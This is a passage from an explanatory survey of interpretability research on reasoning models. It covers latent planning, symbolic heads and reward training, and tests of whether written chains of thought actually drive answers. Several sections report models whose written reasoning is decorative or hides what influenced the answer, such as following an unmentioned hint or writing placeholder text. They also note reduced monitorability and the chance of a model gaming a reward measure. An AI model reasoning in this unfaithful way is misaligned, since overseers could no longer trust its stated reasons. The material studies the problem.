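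Other parts of the disagreement are factual. Researchers can test whether a base model could perform each step before training, whether it performs new steps afterwards, and whether it has stopped solving other problems. Present evidence clearly shows that reward training makes models more reliable and can make long combinations of existing skills practical for the first time. There is much less evidence that reward training without a teacher or further text teaches models steps they could not perform before.

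The practical value of the change depends on whether someone can check the answers. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a base model 1,000 times and keep a program that passes. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file gets only one attempt. To predict what it will do, we need to know how likely each action is, and reward training can change those probabilities a great deal even if every action was already possible.

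### Noughts and crosses

Pass@k can't show what changed inside a model. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) looked for such changes by training models on noughts and crosses, which has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can work out the best moves in each. They used GRPO to train three small instruction-following models, rewarding legal moves, the right format and, in the main task, best moves. They trained some versions on best moves from the start and others on legal moves first.

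| Model | Before reward training, same format | Trained directly | Trained on legal moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 8.0% | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 8.0% | 10.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.4% | 34.6% | 42.1% |

Models trained on legal moves first chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions. Untrained models that had to use the same format did so in 0.4% to 8.0%, so learning the format can't explain the gain.

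Learning to make legal moves explains much of the improvement, though. Before training, the largest model produced a legal move only 12% of the time. In complete games, it forfeited 121 out of 160 with illegal or unreadable moves, while the trained version forfeited none of 154. Even in positions with at least five legal moves, choosing one at random would find a best move 39% of the time. The largest trained model scored 64% on those positions and the other two scored 33% and 32%, so only the largest clearly learned to choose well among legal moves.

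That model had not just memorised positions. In a separate run, Nagar and Tan kept some positions out of training along with all their rotations and mirror images. The model scored 72% on these and 73% on the positions it had trained on.

However, when Nagar and Tan compared the model's moves on pairs of boards that were rotations or mirror images of each other, the moves corresponded only about 57% of the time. A player with a general rule such as "block the line that has two enemy pieces" would make corresponding blocks on both boards. The test partly measures accuracy, since a perfect lookup table of best moves would also give corresponding moves whenever there was only one best move. But accuracy fell from 76% to 50% when the prompt showed the board as a text drawing instead of describing it in words, which also suggests that what the model learned was tied to a particular way of presenting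 the board.

The researchers examined the models' internal activity with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In the largest model, reward training made the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle layers, but strategic situations, such as having to block or having a guaranteed win, remained weakly organised. Probes on the raw activations gave a similar result. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 1.00 for whose turn it was and for the stage of the game, before and after training. For the strategic situation, they scored 0.69 before and 0.68 after.

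Nagar and Tan infer that the model improved by relying more on information already explicit in the prompt. The weak strategic features are consistent with this, but the interventions don't establish it. The researchers took pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves, then copied activations from the model's run on one board into its run on the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the change. Copying activations at three earlier layers had no effect, and neither did changing the information about whose turn it was. The features that training made prominent may therefore have little influence on the move. Knowing the stage of the game also doesn't tell a player which square to take, so the model must use something else to beat random legal play.

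The search could easily have missed it. The researchers trained the sparse autoencoders on general text, looked for a fixed list of game concepts, and examined 11 of the 28 layers. They also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If the model works out threats while it writes, these measurements wouldn't capture that. In one response, the largest model wrote that a move would force its opponent to block and then allow a win. It chose a best move, but described the board incorrectly in the same response.

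## Planning and symbol-like processing inside language models

A language model can compute a good deal that it never writes down. For each token, the network's layers compute a set of activations at that position in the text. Parts of the layers called *attention heads* copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A model could therefore represent a choice in the activations at one word and use it several words later. Nagar and Tan used noughts and crosses to look for features that reward had changed. Other researchers have studied finished models on simpler tasks, where it is easier to say what a plan or a rule would look like.

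### A rhyme word active before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they worked. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, few of them active at any moment. Researchers can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, then intervene on it in the original model.

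Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end, as a system that predicts one word at a time could do.

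When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model chose different connecting words, which suited "habit". They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, which affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about boxes of books, adding "rabbit" produced a line in which the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". Pages don't normally hop, so the added word must have influenced the words before it.

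Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed them in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. The study shows that this kind of planning can happen, but not how common it is.

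It also does not meet the definition of planning that Bush and colleagues applied to Sokoban. The model had two candidate endings, and one of them influenced what it wrote, but the study does not show that it predicted how each line would turn out and chose the better one. The "rabbit" features may have been stronger simply because the first line mentioned a carrot.

### Two conditions, and an accountant

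Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rhyme result into a general test. They say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future word that meets two conditions:

- the representation causes the model to write that word later (forward planning);
- it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

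A model that reads "The capital of Texas" and continues "is Austin" may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" after the name of any state, so its choice of "is" doesn't depend on Austin, and the second condition isn't met.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models use the future words that probes can detect. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In one model, Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last word of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. They then replaced all the activations at that word with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the second animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The probe had found information that had little influence on the choice, or that the model could work out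 again from the rest of the prompt.

Hanna and Ameisen's main test is whether a model chooses correctly between "a" and "an". For example, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", and it can choose the article reliably only if it already has some information about the noun. Of the 458 prompts, 105 needed "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. Of the five Qwen-3 models tested, the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights did better, and the one with 14 billion chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

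In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that favoured "an". When the researchers set the noun features to zero in cases a model had got right, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied these features by five in cases a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which suggests they had a weaker version of the same mechanism. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help.

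A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers froze all the other features so that the noun features could only act directly, and the effect became much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this possibility with a second task, in which there were 5 dogs, 4 of them left, and the model has to write that there "is" 1. The largest model passed this test too, and "is 1" is harder to think of as a single word.

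With couplets, these models showed little more than the modest ability to plan one word ahead. The 14-billion-weight model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually handled the rhyme only near the end of the second line, when attention heads retrieved the sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers replaced that sound with another, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the first condition.

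To test the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written under the new sound. If the model had been preparing for the new rhyme, these lines should have made that rhyme easier to reach than the original lines did, but they made no difference. The researchers found some planning over short phrases, such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

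### A rule with variables

A model might also apply a general rule to unfamiliar items without writing the rule down. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this in Llama3-70B with patterns such as A-B-A, where the third word repeats the first, and A-B-B, where it repeats the second. Here is an A-B-A problem:

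- lamp, river, lamp
- stone, cloud, stone
- fork, moon, …

The answer is "fork". The words are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually occur together doesn't help. The model got 95% of such problems right, and the researchers traced its answers to three groups of attention heads.

| Heads | What they do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | At the third word of a finished line, find the matching earlier word and record its place in the line | "Lamp" and "stone" are both marked as A |
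| Symbolic induction heads | At the end of the prompt, use the marks on the finished lines to predict which variable comes next | A |
| Retrieval heads | Find the word that has this role in the unfinished line | "Fork" |

To check that the first group stores roles instead of words, the researchers paired each problem with another like this:

- river, lamp, lamp
- cloud, stone, stone
- moon, fork, …

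The second problem follows A-B-B, so its answer is also "fork". The first line ends in "lamp" in both problems, but "lamp" has role A in the first and role B in the second. If the heads store roles, copying their activations from the second problem into the first should make the model apply A-B-B to "fork, moon" and answer "moon". The copied activations did push the model towards that answer. Since "moon" is the right answer to neither problem, the researchers can't merely have copied an answer the model had already prepared.

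They also switched off heads one at a time, starting with the most influential. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

The first two groups of heads still carried some information about the particular words, so the variables were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. Still, the mechanism comes close to the definition of symbolic reasoning used for the grid, since it applies one rule to whatever words fill the roles. The study shows this for two very simple patterns, and doesn't show that the same heads could carry out a long proof.

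Nobody built these variables into the network, so the result counts against Marcus's claim that engineers have to supply them. But Marcus also holds that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind, and Yang and colleagues think their findings support that claim.

### Information that many operations can use

The A-B-A heads handle one kind of task. In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether models also have a store of information that many different tasks can draw on. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began by working out, for each layer, how a small change in the activations affects what the model writes at that point or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, they then scored every word in the vocabulary:

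scores = W · J · h

Here h is the activations at one position in one layer, J is the average effect of a change in h on the last layer, and W converts the last layer's activations into word scores. The highest-scoring words are the ones these activations would tend to make the model write across many contexts, even if it never writes them in this one.

When given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the part of the activations that represents "spider" with the part that represents "ant", and the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer matching the new step 70% of the time.

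Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number. If the "spider" pattern had already contained some of the pattern for "8", both swaps would have taken effect at the same depth.

The same swap could also change the answers to several questions. After the researchers exchanged France for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent when the prompt asked for those of France. They tried 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently or the method doesn't read them well.

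For some tasks, the model did not use this information even when it was present. When asked to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model chose Gabriel García Márquez. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Spanish with that of French, it chose Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The model therefore seems to keep track of the language in at least two ways, one for answering questions about it and another for writing in it.

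In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest of these word patterns at each position, but kept those for any word the model was about to write. The heaviest version of this treatment reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated middle step, but hardly changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions or on judging whether a text was favourable. The word patterns never accounted for more than about 10% of the variation in the activations, yet the model depended on them to combine facts.

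The study also tested a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night". The model had already selected "fight" as the rhyme and wrote "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed to fit the new rhyme, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. It is only one example over a short phrase, but it comes from a more capable model than the Qwen models, which showed so little of this planning.

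### One planner or many small mechanisms?

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still deny that language models have a general ability to plan or to follow rules. Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning abilities they found as piecemeal. The models used different mechanisms for articles and for couplets. In a Spanish version of the article task, where the choice was between "el" and "la", Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features, and changing them had almost no effect. A person with a general ability to plan articles could also use it in Spanish, provided they knew the genders of the nouns.

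In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui add to these doubts. They used probes to look for the upcoming rhyme at the line break in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The probes detected it in all three, and more clearly in larger models. But copying activations from one text to another showed that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model relied on this information.

The sceptic can also cite Lindsey and colleagues' study of addition. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92. Another set worked like a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. This method works, but it is not the general rule for carrying digits that children learn.

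The table entry for 6 and 9 was active in written sums and also when the model predicted the year of a journal article. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A small mechanism can therefore be useful in situations that look very different, as long as other parts of the network activate it when it is needed.

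The France and China swaps support the same reply, because several operations used one representation. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also report in *What's the plan?* that they could change the planned rhyme, or the planned answer to a question, in many models, so the effect isn't limited to Claude. A planner can also consist of small parts. The Sokoban network builds routes across the board by extending them one square at a time.

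The reply refutes the claim that these models only store separate responses. It doesn't establish that they have a general planner, because sharing information between operations is different from using it to compare possible futures. None of the experiments with couplets, articles or patterns required the model to reject an attractive first step because of where it would lead, as the Sokoban puzzles did. Much of the evidence for flexible use also comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, and several researchers worked on more than one of these studies.

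### Which stage of training produced them?

Claude was already fully trained before these experiments, so any plan found inside it could have come from any stage of training. The base Qwen models, which were trained only to predict text, give better evidence about which stages are needed. Hanna and Ameisen found that base models with at least 1.7 billion weights chose "an" correctly slightly more often than the instruction-tuned versions used in their main experiments. Success on this task therefore did not require further training. They compared only the models' answers, however, so the base models may use a different mechanism.

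In the dog task, by contrast, only the instruction-tuned models learned to write "is" reliably when one dog remained, although the base models could work out how many were left. Hanna and Ameisen think the difference comes from the mathematics in the later training. Since that training involves more than reward, the comparison doesn't show that reward was responsible.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tests symbol-like processing more directly. Li and Webb trained small networks from random weights, without any reward, to predict the last word of patterns like A-B-A. To see whether a network used roles, they subtracted its average activations for role A at the third word and added those for role B, or the reverse. They counted how often the network gave the answer that the other rule required.

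This almost never happened with 200 training examples, and the networks failed on new problems, but it happened every time with 100,000 examples. The variety of words and rules mattered too. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it happened 5% of the time when the training contained two rules and 95% of the time when it contained ten. These networks had symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama3-70B, but they used a different method to apply the rule to the new words.

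In one experiment, each word appeared in only one role, A or B, throughout training, so networks could succeed by learning each word's role instead of the rule. They scored almost perfectly on familiar kinds of problems, but swapping the roles in their activations had almost no effect. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed. By contrast, training on varied data produced role-based processing even in a plain network without attention heads. Text prediction can therefore produce symbol-like processing by itself, at least when the training text consists of such patterns.

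Later training changes what models represent. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with its fully trained version and found that the later stages added an assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, which appear while the model is still reading the user's message. This change in content doesn't show that the base model couldn't combine facts or prepare for a rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why reward might still encourage planning. When a model learning to predict text favours "a" before "accountant", training corrects it, but the text continues with "an" regardless, so the model never has to finish a sentence it began badly. When it trains on its own answers, it has to continue from whatever it wrote, so poor preparation can reduce its reward. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this. One test would be to run the couplet interventions on a model that fails to prepare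 for its rhymes, train it with reward on tasks that require preparation, and then run the interventions again.

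## Whether written reasoning drives the answer

A language model can prepare a rhyme or combine two facts without writing down the steps, so its written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer. RLVR doesn't directly correct this, because it scores only the final answer.

Suppose a prompt about the six-square grid adds that a teacher recommends going right twice. The model compares the routes in writing and gives the same answer. Three different processes could have produced this text and earned the same reward. The model may have needed the text to compare the routes. It may have settled on the answer while reading the question, in which case the text is decorative. Or it may have copied the teacher and presented the comparison as its reason, which would make the text misleading.

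### Measuring importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure two properties of a chain of thought. The first is *causal importance*. They cut the text short after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full text:

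CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens, p_k is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and the sum runs over every k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½ · (H(p) + H(q))

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

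We can compute the measure for two invented answers to a four-option question, cutting the reasoning after each of four steps instead of after each token.

| Text the model keeps | Decided at the start | Decided at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Steps 1–2 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Steps 1–3 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Steps 1–4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Causal importance** | **0.002** | **0.32** |

In the middle column, only the first cut makes a difference. The divergence between 0.90 and 0.95 is about 0.007, so the average over four steps is 0.002. In the last column, three cuts return the model to chance. Each has a divergence of about 0.42, so the average is 0.32.

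The other property is *sufficiency*, which is whether a reader can recover the answer from the text. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second language model, once with the question and once without. The text scores 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. "Going right twice takes two steps and the route through D takes four" would probably pass, while "compare the routes and choose the best" would not. A text can pass even if some of its steps are missing.

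### What reward did to the text

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model, with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, including ciphers, Sudoku and matrix operations. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the model's written reasoning short barely changed the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

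To test whether the models needed the written reasoning, the researchers retrained them to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that answered directly scored about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the models that wrote out their reasoning scored about 18 points higher. The two measures therefore help identify the tasks where written reasoning improves the answers.

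In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki came to write "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions. Other models replaced their calculations with a vague plan. On matrix puzzles, the text came to describe the operations in general terms and showed no intermediate matrices, although accuracy improved.

The results show that rewarding correct answers does not reliably make those answers depend on the written reasoning. Causal importance fell on just under half of the tasks, which is too few to show that reward usually makes the reasoning irrelevant to the answer. On difficult competition mathematics, the same training raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Sufficiency also generally improved in a model with 7 billion weights. All these models are small and could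 write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to train the model on worked solutions from a stronger model before reward training. They used eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero, and removed the final answers from the solutions so that the model would learn a method. With 64 solutions, causal importance rose to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65 by the end of reward training, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 without any solutions. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of solutions.

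The second remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + α · sufficiency

or the same with causal importance. This kept accuracy at about the level of ordinary RLVR, and rewarding either measure generally improved the other. There is a risk in rewarding a measurement, because a model can learn to satisfy the measurement alone. It could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, for example. The researchers removed such restatements and still found an improvement. It is harder to rule out that a model rewarded for causal importance has merely learned to give poor answers when someone cuts its reasoning short. The rise in sufficiency makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

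### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can also influence an answer in a known way and check whether the written reasoning mentions the influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical test. Researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is not the original answer. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

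Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reward-trained reasoning models mentioned relying on hints less than 20% of the time, according to Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Reasoning models may still be more open about this than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without this training, but the comparison used only hints about someone's opinion.

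The test has to allow for answers that change by chance. A model that changes its answer on 12% of repeated questions without any hint will switch to any given one of the other three options about 4% of the time. When a model switches to the hinted option by chance, the hint had no influence for the written reasoning to mention.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. A model might consider C because the professor named it, find a good argument for C, and write down only the argument. If the argument led the model to choose C, the text is incomplete but not false. The omission still matters for prediction, because someone reading the text couldn't tell that the answer would have changed if the professor had named D.

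A reasoning step that mentions the hint doesn't necessarily affect the answer either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each reasoning step changes the model's final answer. When the prompt contained a hint, usually no step made much difference, including the steps that mentioned the hint. The hint had apparently already influenced the answer through the prompt, so the written reasoning could describe that influence accurately without affecting the answer itself.

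### Traces from the wrong maze

A model that needs to write out its reasoning may not need that reasoning to be correct. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks from random weights to solve mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The networks learned to write a record of a search by A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, before giving each solution.

A* scores each square by adding the steps taken to reach it and the distance left to the goal if there were no walls. On the six-square grid, with A as the start and C as the goal, B scores 1 + 1 = 2 and D scores 1 + 3 = 4, so A* explores B first. The record lists every square the search considers and explores. A program can check each line of such a record, which is rarely possible with reasoning in English.

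The researchers trained some networks on the correct search record for each maze. For others, they swapped the records between mazes, so each maze came with a record of a search through a different maze, followed by its own correct route. They then trained both groups further with GRPO, rewarding correct routes.

| Mazes and records in training | Solved before reward | Solved after reward | Valid records before | Valid records after |
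|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct records | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| No loops, swapped records | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Loops allowed, correct records | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Loops allowed, swapped records | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns give the share of correct solutions that followed a valid record. The networks trained on irrelevant records solved more mazes than those trained on correct records, both before and after reward training. In mazes with loops, reward training made the routes much better and the records much worse. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that this should not be surprising, because this kind of training usually ignores the content of the intermediate text.

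Writing a record still helped a great deal, even when the record described another maze. A network trained on loop-free mazes without records solved only 10% of them. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the records and recovered as they swapped more. The network might also use the extra tokens for computation that the words don't express, but these results don't show whether it does.

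This shows a limit of the causal-importance measure, which can detect that an answer depends on the text but not whether it depends on the text's meaning. If cutting a swapped record short ruined the network's answer, the record would score highly even though its content had nothing to do with the maze.

A long chain of thought is also weak evidence that a model is working harder on a harder problem. On mazes like those in its training, one network wrote longer reasoning when A* needed a longer search, but this relation disappeared on mazes of an unfamiliar type.

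These networks learned only from mazes, whereas a language model has learned what words mean from a vast amount of other text. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after training an 8-billion-weight language model on the same mazes. The experiment shows that correct intermediate text is unnecessary for this task, but models may use the meaning of what they write on other tasks.

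### When a problem is too hard to answer at once

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps of computation before it produces a token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to carry intermediate results forward in its text. Defenders of written reasoning argue that hard tasks can therefore force a model to use it.

Jia and Mu tested this in September 2026 by planting errors. They took solutions that a model had got right, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. If the model follows the error to a wrong answer, what it wrote has influenced the result. They report these figures for Gemma-2-9B:

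| Tasks | Accuracy without planted errors | Followed a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had changed numbers in the arithmetic but planted false statements in the other tasks, so the comparison could not separate the type of error from the difficulty of the task. They then tested false statements on school arithmetic, which misled the model in 6.5% of cases, and changed numbers on a harder arithmetic task, which misled it in 64.5%. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty explains almost all the variation and the type of error almost none.

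That conclusion is too strong. On the harder arithmetic task and two similar ones, false statements misled the model in only 19% to 24% of cases, so the type of error clearly mattered there. The model may also follow an error because it failed to detect it, which is more likely on a hard problem. A model that detects and corrects an error has also used the text. The experiment still gives good evidence that the wording of a chain of thought can change the answer, and that it does so more often when the task is difficult for the model.

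Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, reached a similar result with much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict the final answer from unfinished reasoning by applying probes to the activations, making the model answer early, and having another language model read the text. On general-knowledge questions, the models settled on an answer early but kept writing as though they had not. The probes and the early answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the other language model could predict the final answer from the text.

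On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probes and the reader improved as the text grew, with a value near 0 meaning they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged behind its activations.

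Backtracking and "aha" moments appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed a large change in the expected answer. This gives some reason to take such moments seriously, including those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. However, the evidence was inconsistent on whether the change happened at the same point in the text as these moments.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could read the final answer earlier in larger models, so reasoning that a small model needs may have no effect on a more capable model's answer. Written reasoning can also become less useful for monitoring from one release to the next. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

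### Agents that answer against their own beliefs

An agent acts many times before its task ends, so researchers can compare what it writes at each turn with what it does next. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) makes this comparison in games where the agent has to find hidden information.

In one game, an object is under one of four cups. The agent can lift a cup or name its final answer, and before each action it writes which cups are still possible. After finding cups 1 and 3 empty, it should write "cups 2, 4" and lift one of them. The researchers told the agents to answer only when the evidence was sufficient, yet untrained agents often wrote that several answers were possible and then gave one anyway. Across three models and three sets of tasks, agents gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient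 and their text still listed several answers.

Rewarding the final answer is a weak remedy. An agent that names cup 4 at this point earns the full reward half the time, and after a lucky guess the update strengthens guessing. Lifting another cup would earn more on average, but an agent that searches carefully and then misreads what it sees gets nothing. Agents trained using GRPO with this reward were on average 1 percentage point less accurate than the untrained agents.

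Sin and colleagues instead had the simulator work out which answers the evidence still allowed and score each action accordingly. With two cups left, lifting either scored 0 and naming either scored about −7.4, wherever the object was. Agents trained this way answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and their text listed several possibilities. Their accuracy was on average 17.1 points higher than that of the untrained agents.

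The reward did not depend on the written beliefs, and the beliefs did not become consistently more accurate. On tabletop games such as the cups task, when a trained agent's last belief named a single answer, that answer was right only 57% of the time. The agents improved mainly by waiting until the written belief named one answer. Adding a reward for accurate beliefs did not improve accuracy further.

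Sin and colleagues describe the trained agents as acting on their beliefs. The close match between text and action fits that description, but the same activations could produce both without the text influencing the action. Researchers could test this by changing "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4" just before the agent acts, leaving the earlier observations as they were. An agent that relies on its written belief should then name cup 4, while one that relies on the observations should lift another cup.

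## Which description predicts an agent's actions

Before we let an agent send emails or drive a car, we want to know what it will do in situations its training didn't cover. We can base a forecast on the rewards it received in training, on a goal we attribute to it, or on readings of its internal state. These forecasts usually agree under training conditions, so we have to change the conditions to compare them.

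### A closed route and a moved coin

We add a third row to the six-square grid and mark the goal with a coin. In training, the agent always starts on A, the coin is always on C, and the agent learns to walk along the top row. For the test, we freeze the agent's weights, put a wall between A and B, and move the coin to G.

| A (start, wall on the right) | B | C (usual place of the coin) |
|---|---|---|
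| D | E | F |
| G (coin) | H | I |

The simplest forecast from the reward history is that the agent repeats the action that earned reward on A, so it steps right and hits the wall. If it steps right with probability 0.99 each time and otherwise goes down, it has a 90% chance of still being on A after ten steps.

We have to choose a goal before we can predict an agent's actions from it. An agent that pursues the coin should go down twice, while one that pursues square C should go down and then turn right at D. The training record fits both goals equally well, because the coin was always on C during training.

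Suppose researchers forecast the agent's actions from its internal state, using activations they have found to store a direction for each square, like the route channels in the Sokoban network. Before the agent moves, these activations store "down" for A, "right" for D, "up" for E and "right" for B.

| Basis of the forecast | Move from A | Move from D |
|---|---|---|
| Habit learned from reward | Right, into the wall | No clear forecast |
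| Goal: the coin | Down | Down |
| Goal: square C | Down | Right |
| Stored directions | Down | Right |

If the agent goes down from A, the habit forecast was probably wrong, but we won't know which goal it pursues until it moves from D. We can identify the goal from the stored directions before either move, provided that the network uses them to choose its moves.

### Dennett's intentional stance

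Dennett called forecasting from goals the *intentional stance*. The forecaster treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The alternatives are to predict from the system's physical make-up or from what its designers built it to do. On Dennett's view, successful prediction justifies attributing beliefs and goals to the system, so the forecaster doesn't have to find them inside it first.

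*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, by Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of describing a machine as an intentional agent is good evidence that it really is one. This is its reply to the objection that the description is only a useful way of talking. The description's usefulness is not evidence that the machine plans, however. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) accepts that an agent may have no access to the rationale for its behaviour, for example when the behaviour comes from learning instead of planning.

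For forecasting, the bigger problem is that many goals can fit the same behaviour, as "the coin" and "square C" do here. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, if we double every reward on the grid, the best moves stay the same everywhere, so we don't need to know which version the agent pursues.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour can uniquely separate an agent's goal from its method of pursuing it, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. For example, an agent that wants to reach C and always picks the best move behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid C and always picks the worst. This ambiguity matters less for predicting the agent's moves than for giving it what it wants, since both descriptions predict the same moves.

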